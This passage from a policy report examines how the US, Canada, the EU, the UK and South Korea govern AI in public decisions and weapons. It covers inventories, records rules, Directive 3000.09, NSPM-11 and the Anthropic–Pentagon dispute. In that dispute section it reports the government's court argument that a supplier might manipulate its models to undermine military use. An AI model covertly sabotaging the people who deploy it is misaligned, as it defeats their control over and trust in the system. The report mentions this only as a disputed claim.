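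GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 early inventories it analyzed, and separately found that one of DHS's two cybersecurity entries was not AI. By 2024 the forms included harder questions, but agencies often didn't answer them. New America found that 90 percent of DHS's 2024 entries left blank the three questions on adverse impacts, reducing disparities between demographic groups, and appeals. Only 16 percent of the uses that DHS obtained from contractors had information on how well the model performed.

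### Which AI materials an agency must keep

Even a complete inventory helps little with one person's case, for which the agency needs the tool's output and a record of what the reviewer did with it. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which Graham reported on August 28, 2026, explains which of these materials count as federal records. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a record. Whether material counts depends on how the agency uses it, including whether staff relied on it for a decision, shared it or saved it in an agency system.

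Applied to the fraud example, the guidance suggests these results:

| Material | Likely status |
| --- | --- |
| A flag saved in the claim file and used to stop a payment | Federal record |
| A chatbot prompt saved in an agency system and sent to a colleague for official work | Federal record |
| A log that the agency uses to investigate wrong flags | Federal record |
| A model or code that a contractor wrote for the agency | Federal record |
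| An employee's own log of queries, kept only as a memory aid | Personal file |
| A rough draft that nobody circulated or relied on | Not a record |

The difficult cases involve unsaved material that affects a decision. Suppose a reviewer asks a chatbot whether a claimant's explanation sounds credible, reads the answer and closes the window. Under the guidance, an agency has not necessarily "received" information that stays on an outside platform, but the reviewer's reliance on the answer counts in favor of treating it as a record. Few reviewers will work through that test during a busy shift. An agency can avoid the problem by having its tools automatically save any exchange about a claim to the claim file.

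An agency may destroy federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. It may destroy a "transitory" record when nobody needs it anymore, and an "intermediary" record once the next record exists. An agency that treated the original flag as an intermediary record could therefore delete it after writing the final decision. It could not then calculate its override rate or show an appeals officer what the first reviewer saw.

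The guidance covers only the Federal Records Act and does not set AI governance policy, so an agency can follow it and still lack the evidence it needs under M-25-21. That memo calls for proper documentation of the system and its use and, where possible, for processes that make monitoring traceable. For each flag, the agency should keep the output, the model version, the evidence shown to the reviewer, and the reviewer's decision and reason. It should keep these records at least until the appeal period has ended and the next reassessment is complete.

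Storage would cost little, since a month's 20,000 flags, at 50 kilobytes each, would take up about one gigabyte. Privacy is the greater concern, because the files would hold unproven suspicions about thousands of honest people. The agency should restrict who can open them and set a deletion date that complies with the records schedule.

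## Military and intelligence uses

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, so its seven practices do not protect people flagged by an intelligence tool or selected as targets by a weapon. In a footnote, M-25-21 refers agencies to the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence agencies' AI ethics principles, and a directive on autonomous weapons. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 now applies to national security AI as a whole.

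The US Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since an executive order of September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### What the weapons directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive sets conditions for building and using such weapons, but Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for the policy, stressed that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

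| Type of weapon | What a person decides | Senior review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | Which individual targets or specific group to attack. The weapon may then track them and time the shot | Not required |
| Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Whether to activate the weapon, and whether to step in and stop an attack | Required, except when it defends bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles by attacking objects |
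| Autonomous, without a supervising operator | Whether, when and where to activate the weapon | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming |

Suppose an officer sends 20 armed drones against tanks. Under the directive, the drones are semi-autonomous if the officer selects a particular column of tanks, even if they find their own way to it. They are autonomous if the officer tells them to attack any tank of a certain model inside a 10-kilometer square for the next 30 minutes, because a model of tank is not a specific target group under the directive. In that case, the officer has used judgment about the place, time and kind of target, but has not approved any individual strike. A drone that cannot finish within those limits must break off or get further input from an operator.

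The second kind of mission needs approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design, the test plans, the risks to people and objects that are not targets, and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The three officials then check what has been done, including whether operators are trained, whether the controls for switching functions off are clear, and whether the system has been tested against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

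The exceptions cover only attacks on objects, so an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets needs this review unless an earlier approval covers it. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need", but the directive's testing rules and its standard of human judgment still apply.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The directive requires rigorous testing of weapons that contain AI, both during development and in realistic operations, but sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, and lets officials decide which levels are acceptable.

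The directive does not cover cyber operations, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. It also binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

### Targeting software and the update due in September

The exclusion of systems that are not weapons matters more as the US military uses AI to find targets, because a program that only recommends targets to an officer may not count as a weapon system. The military confirmed that it used AI tools in the conflict with Iran and said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research center CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and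 decides when to strike should count as a weapon system.

How carefully officers can review targets depends on their workload. If a targeting program proposes 600 targets a day and ten officers each spend eight hours checking them, they have eight minutes per target. That is enough time to look at an image but perhaps not to learn that a warehouse now shelters families. The military could truthfully report that a person approved every strike, even though the officers would be as exposed to automation bias as a fraud reviewer with too many files.

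The 2023 version appears to be the latest public text of the directive. President Trump ordered an update by September 3, 2026, but no new version seems to have been published by early December. A 2023 law requires the department to notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of modifying the directive. In an article on the expected update, Just Security argues that the directive needs tighter definitions rather than a complete overhaul, because people use "autonomous weapons" to mean several different things.

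Congress may also put the standard into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses. The House committee's shorter version gives the Pentagon more freedom, and in the summer it was unclear whether the Senate's rules would survive.

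### The 2024 safeguards and the 2026 memorandum

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on October 24, 2024, and the White House released a companion framework for AI in national security systems. The framework banned certain uses outright, including:

- tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights
- inferring someone's religion, race or political identity from biometric data alone
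- making the final decision on a person's immigration status
- estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people
- removing a person from steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

It also had a high-impact category for AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions that could seriously endanger national security, rights or safety. Examples were tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, and labeling someone a suspected terrorist. For these uses, agencies had to assess risks, test the system, train operators, guard against overreliance on it and make particular people accountable. A chief AI officer could waive a safeguard in writing for a particular system.

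The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, rescinds the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but presumably rescinds it too, because the framework existed to carry out the Biden memorandum.

| | October 2024 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited uses | A detailed list | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
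| High-impact uses | A defined category with minimum safeguards | No such category in the memorandum |
| Human oversight | Training, human accountability and measures against overreliance | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable, and systems must be "steerable, and controllable" |
| Waivers | Excused a system from a safeguard | Let an agency keep a supplier it would otherwise have to drop |
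| Inventory | Annual list of high-impact uses, sent to the White House | None in the memorandum, though a later policy must set reporting requirements |

The new memorandum keeps general duties to test AI, obey the Constitution and protect Americans' privacy. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, both of which a person can do after the AI has acted. Its ban on "unlawful" surveillance adds little, because such surveillance was already illegal.

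More specific duties may follow, because the memorandum gave OMB and the interagency Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to issue a policy on AI in these systems that is consistent with M-25-21 to the extent "appropriate". That policy could apply most of the seven minimum practices to classified work, or very few. The memorandum does not require the policy to be published, and it also orders a classified annex.

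Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The White House argues that earlier administrations held back AI adoption with bureaucracy while rivals pressed ahead with little regard for human oversight. It presents the clear chain of command, from elected leaders down to troops, as the safeguard. That chain establishes who is accountable for a bad strike, but the people in it still need a way to recognize a bad recommendation before acting on it.

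### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear clause in the 2024 framework was executive policy, and NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. The closest enacted law appears to be a provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. It states as national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. As a statement of policy, it is weaker than a ban on a specific act.

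The Senate committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Liang. Members of both parties had sought a similar rule in 2023. The draft omits the ban on AI choosing nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill.

Even under a complete ban on AI launch decisions, the president could still order a launch because of an AI system's mistake. The system might wrongly report incoming missiles when the president has only minutes to respond. Rules for testing warning systems and checking them against independent sensors would address that danger better than a rule about who gives the order.

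### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its bans on the department using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

The company's chief executive set out its reasons on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons and accepts that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to defense, but objects that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons and that proper guardrails do not exist yet. The company had offered to work with the department on reliability, but Amodei says the department did not accept.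 Amodei also argues that surveillance law has fallen behind, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. The two sides may have meant different things, although this sounds like Anthropic's position. An officer who launches the 20 drones at any tank in the square is involved, and Directive 3000.09 could allow the mission. Anthropic's limit would rule it out because the drones choose and attack their targets without a person. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's proposed contract language made "virtually no progress" on either limit, Fortune (2026) reported.

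On February 27 and March 3, the president and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The government argued in court that Hegseth could not trust the company, which might manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In a statement quoted by Fox News, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said the power to run military operations lies with the president and the department, "not a tech company".

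Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had issued two designations under different statutes, according to its brief (Anthropic, 2026). In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of them. The company had not shown that the government had chilled its speech during the case, MeriTalk reported. In the other case, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the designation unlawful on August 27, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She wrote that the government cannot use an empty claim of national security as "a blank check" for punishing its critics. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin called the government's record "slim" and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a threat. Axios expected the government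 to appeal, and the Washington case was still pending at that point.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defended the Pentagon. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military faces uncertainty if it depends on a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This is a fair concern about a company that might shut off a system during an operation. It applies less well to limits that both sides can read before signing, since the department can choose another supplier. Amodei accepted that the department could do so and offered to help with the transition.

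NSPM-11 now applies the Pentagon's position to the whole national security enterprise. It calls for contract terms that stop any company from disabling or restricting AI that troops depend on, and orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can keep such a supplier for up to a year but must report the exception to the White House within 30 days.

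A contract limit is a poor substitute for public rules because it binds only one company's product, and a competitor can accept broader terms. But an "any lawful use" standard protects only as much as the law does. The law does not require a human to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. The court's ruling concerned retaliation, so the department and Congress still decide how much human judgment a weapon needs.

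### Hegseth's plans for autonomous warfare

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports his view that Ukraine shows no single type of drone wins wars and a military needs a system built to adapt quickly. The plan is to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", move money and decisions closer to front-line units, and create military careers in autonomy. The Project Agincourt team is preparing the command, which should begin work by October 1, 2027.

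A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its draft bill includes permission for a robotic and autonomous systems command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports obtaining a November 30 memo that sets deadlines of December 31 for consulting Congress and January 7, 2027, for nominating a commander. If legislation does not come, according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

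Neither report describes a new standard of human judgment, and Directive 3000.09 applies to combatant commands. The directive's rules could conflict with the pace Hegseth wants, because a weapon needs a new senior review when its algorithms, targets or operating environment "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. A unit that updates its drones' targeting software every two weeks would produce 26 versions a year, and the directive doesn't specify when small changes add up to a substantial one. Officials could reduce the delay by approving a range of changes in advance and setting tests that each version must pass.

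Speed has a safety benefit because engineers who can update software quickly can also correct dangerous faults quickly. The directive requires proof of this ability before a weapon enters service. But someone has to test the corrections, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds.

### Who can check secret systems

The public has almost no part in these decisions. Only federal employees and service members may sit on the working group that supports weapons reviews. NSPM-11 calls for close work with companies and academics but has no provision for consulting anyone else. People outside government can read the directive and the unclassified memorandum but usually cannot learn which systems went through review.

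Congress can learn more than the public. A law passed in 2024 requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The next year's defense act added provisions on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The act also requires the department to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Members who read classified reports can hold hearings or cut funding, but they often cannot tell voters what they learned.

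Inspectors general can examine classified programs from inside. The defense secretary may block an inquiry to protect matters such as sensitive operational plans, in which case the inspector general must inform Congress within 30 days. An inspector general could usefully start by requesting a weapon's two approvals, or the written finding that it did not need them, along with its legal review, its test results and a list of changes since approval.

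Departments such as Defense and Homeland Security also have privacy and civil liberties officers, who advise their departments and report to Congress, publishing what secrecy rules allow. They can ask whether an intelligence tool collects Americans' data, but they do not normally review strikes abroad, and no comparable office represents foreigners whom a weapon may wrongly select as targets.

Secrecy can protect officials' reputations, but it also makes weapons harder to deceive. An enemy who knew what a drone's software looks for could disguise a launcher as a school bus or make a bus look like a launcher. Speed can also save lives, since a crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. The directive already allows for this by exempting many defensive weapons from senior review. The argument for speed is weaker for target lists that staff compile over hours or days, because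 a second person has time to check the evidence.

Human Rights Watch has asked the Pentagon to make its weapons reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers. The department could meet part of that request by publishing how many weapons it approved, rejected and excused from review each year, without naming them. If it approved only one weapon in a year, an enemy might infer from the figure that there was something new, but the department could delay publication or combine the figures for several years.

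## How other governments write the same duties

The European Union and South Korea exclude military AI from their main AI laws, much as M-25-21 excludes national security systems. For civilian decisions, both, along with Canada and the United Kingdom, have settled some questions that the American memo leaves to each agency, such as when a person must make the final decision and what power a reviewer must have.

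| | Canada | European Union | United Kingdom | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instrument | Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last amended June 2025 | AI Act of 2024, amended in 2026 | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026 |
| What triggers the duty | A system that assists or replaces an official's judgment in an administrative decision | A use on a list of high-risk purposes, with exceptions for minor roles | A significant decision about a person, made without meaningful human involvement | AI in listed fields that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights |
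| What the human must do | Make the final decision at the two higher risk levels | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Take a meaningful part in the decision, or review it on request | Manage and supervise the system |
| Who has a say | Government lawyers and, above the lowest level, expert reviewers | Affected people "where appropriate", under data protection law. Employers must inform workers | Affected people "where appropriate", under data protection law | No express duty to consult affected people |
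| What the individual gets | Notice, reasons for a refusal, and information on how to challenge it | Notice, an explanation of the AI's role in a harmful decision, and a way to complain | Information, a chance to respond, human review and a right to contest | Notice, and an explanation as far as is technically feasible |
| Who enforces | The Treasury Board and its secretariat | National regulators | The data protection regulator and the courts | The science ministry |

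### How Canada turns answers into a risk level

Canada's directive comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, and instructs federal departments. Like an OMB memo, it can change without a vote in the legislature. It applies to technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", including software that only follows written rules. A program that rejects claims from anyone whose income is above a limit would fall under the Canadian rules but not the American ones.

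The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers partly automated decisions, and lists appointments to the public service among the decisions covered. In the hiring example, the directive would apply even if a specialist read all 400 applications and recorded independent reasons. Departments can't avoid it by arguing that the software's output is not a principal basis for the decision. The drawback is that they must assess many simple tools that an American agency could ignore.

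Each department fills in a questionnaire, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The score follows four steps:

1. Add up the risk points.
2. If the department earned at least 80 percent of the mitigation points (62 or more), deduct 15 percent from the risk points.
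3. Divide the result by 169.
4. Read off the level from the percentage.

The level then determines most of the safeguards. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives their draft wording, which may differ in places from the version adopted in June 2025.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
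| Human involvement | Staff check quality and can override | Same as Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | A general account on a website | Also individual reasons for any refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

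All four levels require a plain-language notice that a system will make or assist the decision. The reasons given to each person must include the main factors behind the output and how officers used it. In the fraud example, the woman in the shelter would learn that her address caused the flag, which M-25-21 does not require the agency to disclose.

### Scoring a study permit tool

Canada's immigration department assessed a model that helps decide whether foreign students already in the country may extend their study permits. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) reports 58 risk points and 69 mitigation points. The calculation is:

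- 69 is above the threshold of 62, so the department gets the deduction.
- 58 × 0.85 = 49.3
- 49.3 ÷ 169 = 29 percent, which is Level II.

Without the deduction, the score would have been 34 percent, which is also Level II. According to the Open Government Portal, the department later modified its record of the assessment on March 31, 2026, so the current scores may differ.

Level II would have let the model decide alone, but the department chose a stricter design. The model sorts applications with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. It can find that a routine applicant is eligible but can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. All other files go to an officer. Officers also check all applicants for security and criminal concerns, make the final decision, and can reverse the model's finding on eligibility.

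This protects students from an automated refusal, but the model could still approve someone who is not eligible, and a student whose file it sends to an officer may wait longer. Extensions were taking 162 days on average when the department published the assessment. The department plans to compare the model's findings with officers' decisions and check error rates across demographic groups.

To limit automation bias, the department does not show officers the model's rules or analysis. An officer who can't see the reasoning is less likely to copy it, but also can't spot a flaw in it. Withholding the reasoning is reasonable when a tool only approves people, but a reviewer checking a flag for suspected fraud needs to know what caused it.

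The department consulted staff unions while the project was still a concept. Immigration News Canada's list of those consulted includes other parts of government but no students or groups that represent them.

### Weak points in the Canadian score

The deduction can remove the duty to have a person decide. A system with 95 risk points scores 56 percent of the maximum, which puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 48 percent, or Level II, where the system can decide alone. The department may have reduced the risk, but it can earn some mitigation points for paperwork, such as keeping a log of changes.

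Consultation counts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department that consulted nobody could still earn 67, or 87 percent, and qualify for the deduction. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring option, so not finding out the answer to a risk question can lower its risk score.

An older assessment, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, shows how much the rating depends on the department's own answers. It covers a model that sorts requests to recalculate unemployment benefits, which then numbered about 300,000 a year. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the payment, so that the department can close the files where the payment would not change. The department answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable and that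 the stakes were not very high, and the model was rated Level I.

The assessment reports that the model identifies files with no change at a rate of 90 percent. If this means nine in ten "no change" predictions are right, closing 100,000 files would leave 10,000 people with the wrong payment, and some would be paid too little. The department planned random checks, and officers would recalculate a benefit if the claimant asked about it. But Level I did not then require notice, so claimants had little reason to ask. The 2024 draft partly fixes this by requiring notice at every level.

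Peer review is an outside check on such answers, and Canadian departments must publish the review or a summary of it. Under M-25-21, the independent review can be internal and unpublished. But the Canadian directive lets departments hire a contractor as the reviewer, even though the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest.

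### Compliance with the Canadian directive

Departments have often been slow to publish assessments. In 2024, five years after the directive began, The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted only 18 published assessments. Law professor Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that only some of the assessments meant to be on the government's open data portal are there.

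The rules themselves caused some of the delay. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a staff consultation paper, found the directive unclear about when departments had to complete and release assessments and peer reviews. The later draft requires both before a system goes into use. According to *SCITUS* (2026), a study of Canadian AI rules, departments had until June 24, 2026, to make existing systems comply with the directive.

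In November 2025, the Canadian government published its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries. Many of these systems may play no part in decisions about individuals, so the register doesn't show that 391 assessments were missing. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials assembled the register partly from access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. They would have needed those sources less if departments had published complete assessments. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das and Ahmed (2026) analyzed all 409 entries and argue that a register doesn't neutrally reflect what government does, because its categories help determine what officials must answer for.

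The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set vague penalties, allowing any measure available under the law on federal finances. The 2024 draft drops that section and instead has the government's chief information officer monitor departments, recommend improvements and publish a yearly summary of what the departments report.

Canada has a better record than OMB of consulting on the rules. For the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), officials circulated proposed changes for comment, with the old and new text side by side. OMB did not publish a draft of M-25-21.

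### What the EU requires of suppliers and authorities

The EU's AI Act splits oversight between the supplier, which must build a system that people can control, and the "deployer" that uses it, which may be a government body. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
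- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

An American agency may discover after signing a contract that users can't reject a tool's outputs or stop it safely. The EU rule makes the supplier responsible for ensuring that users can do both before the tool is sold. Small suppliers may find compliance expensive, and governments will probably pay some of the cost through higher prices.

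Article 26 requires the public body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* presents this as a step beyond the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires human involvement to be meaningful but is less specific about who should do it. M-25-21 does not expressly require the people overseeing a system to have this authority. In the fraud example, three reviewers with 1.4 minutes per flag would have a good argument that they lacked the necessary support.

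The EU text still does not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Telling people about automation bias is a weak protection, since training does not reliably eliminate it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, examines common misconceptions about human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A later EDPS checklist (2026) calls for "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe" oversight when the risk is high and allows a lighter approach for other uses.

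For facial recognition and other remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match before an authority acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are the most likely to use the technology, if they consider the rule disproportionate.

### Which uses the EU treats as high-risk

The EU list of high-risk purposes includes hiring, policing, migration, and decisions to grant, reduce or take back public benefits. A system with a listed purpose is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. This resembles the American argument that a tool merely supports a decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal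 data to evaluate them automatically. A tool that scores benefit claimants for fraud could therefore hardly qualify, even if staff checked its flags carefully.

Before first using most listed systems, a public authority must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. It covers:

- how and how often the authority will use the system
- who is likely to be affected, and how the system could harm them
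- how human oversight will work
- what the authority will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The authority sends the assessment results to a regulator, and a summary goes into an EU database. These summaries could tell the public more about oversight than American inventories do, but police and migration authorities register in a section closed to the public. The Act's preamble encourages authorities to involve affected groups in the assessment where appropriate, but the binding text does not require it.

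Individuals subject to an AI-assisted decision must receive notice. If the decision seriously harms them, they can also request an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

### The delay, and what EU law already provides

None of these high-risk duties yet bind a national benefits office. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the 2026 amendments moved the date for the listed uses to December 2, 2027. Supporters of the delay argued that technical standards were not ready. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030, for high-risk systems already in use before the main date, unless a significant design change brings them under the Act sooner. M-25-21's duties are less demanding, but they took effect in April 2026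 and already cover people facing decisions now.

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, generally gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An organization therefore can't always avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to someone else. The test resembles a broad reading of "principal basis", and a court can settle disputes over it.

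Enforcement can come too late to prevent harm. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for its treatment of childcare benefit applicants. The administration had unlawfully used nationality, including as a factor in an algorithm that flagged applications as risky. Staff reviewed the flagged applications, but according to Amnesty International they did not learn why the algorithm had flagged them. The fine established that a public body had broken the law, but it also moved money from one part of the Dutch state to another. Under the AI Act, each EU country decides whether regulators may fine public authorities, and to what extent.

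### The British test of meaningful involvement

British data protection law once followed the EU rule and barred most significant decisions made without human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this restriction. Since February 2026, organizations have generally been able to automate such decisions, but only if they tell the person affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records.

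These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that human review therefore helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and that the law may also require review afterward. In both cases, according to LOTI, it should be "timely, meaningful, and competent".

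A British agency can thus avoid the safeguards by adding a reviewer, as an American agency can by arguing that the reviewer makes the decision. Unlike in the United States, whether the British safeguards apply depends partly on the quality of the review, which a regulator outside the agency can examine. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on March 31, 2026. According to Inside Privacy, the draft requires active rather than token involvement and lists criteria for judging it. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and be able to influence it before it takes effect.

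Under that test, the fraud tool almost certainly makes automated decisions if it stops payments before anyone looks at the flags. If a reviewer must approve each stop but has 1.4 minutes to do so, the agency would struggle to call the involvement meaningful. It would have a much better case if the reviewer had six minutes, access to wage records and the power to reject the flag. The claimant might then lose the right to contest an automated decision, but LOTI notes that other data protection and public-sector rules may still require human review and transparency.

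The draft guidance also notes that the same decision can affect people very differently. Freezing a bank account may be a nuisance to one person and leave another unable to buy food. Inside Privacy reports that the regulator encourages organizations to give everyone the safeguards unless they can reliably tell who would be seriously affected. An agency that stops benefits would find that hard, so the sensible course is to offer review to everyone it flags.

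The British test is flexible because it is applied case by case, but this leaves organizations uncertain how it will apply to them. A minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, which could clarify the test or weaken it. The law does not create a public list of the systems in use. A separate government standard requires central departments to publish records of many algorithmic tools, but a House of Commons committee found only 33 records as of January 2025.

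### South Korea's duties for high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers companies and public bodies that develop AI or offer services using it. Its high-impact fields include health care, energy, transport, hiring, loans, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, and official decisions about who qualifies for public services. For high-impact AI, the operator must manage risks, protect users, provide for human management and supervision, and keep records of these measures. It must also plan to explain the AI's results and main criteria as far as technically feasible.

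An operator unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. M-25-21 does not offer agencies an equivalent ruling from outside the agency. Ministry rulings could give similar systems the same classification, but they depend on operators admitting they are unsure, and operators could face delays if many of them ask.

The Act's oversight duty is about as general as the American one. The Act does not require a person to approve each decision, and it sets no standard for how well supervisors catch errors. Operators need only make an effort to assess effects on basic rights, whereas M-25-21 makes an impact assessment compulsory. To encourage assessments, the Act directs public bodies buying high-impact AI to give priority to products that have been assessed.

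Human review may also take systems out of the Korean rules. When the Act took effect, the ministry reportedly treated human involvement in the final decision as a reason to find a system not high-impact, and named highly autonomous vehicles as the clearest example of a high-impact system. If that reading holds, most tools that advise officials could fall outside the oversight duties, including some in fields the Act lists.

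The Act also distinguishes operators from users. A ministry that offers citizens an AI service is probably an operator, but one that buys a tool to screen its own job applicants may count only as a user. The supplier would then have to arrange supervision of a system whose daily use it doesn't control. The EU avoids this problem by giving deployers their own duties.

Fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government planned to wait at least a year before imposing any. The delay gives operators time to learn the rules, but it also means the first year provides little evidence of whether they comply.

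## Who can enforce the requirements

M-25-21 sets no fine or other penalty for an agency that ignores it. At most, an agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply, and the agency itself judges whether its AI complies. Other bodies can investigate or pressure an agency, but most cannot order it to change anything.

| Enforcer | What it can do | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
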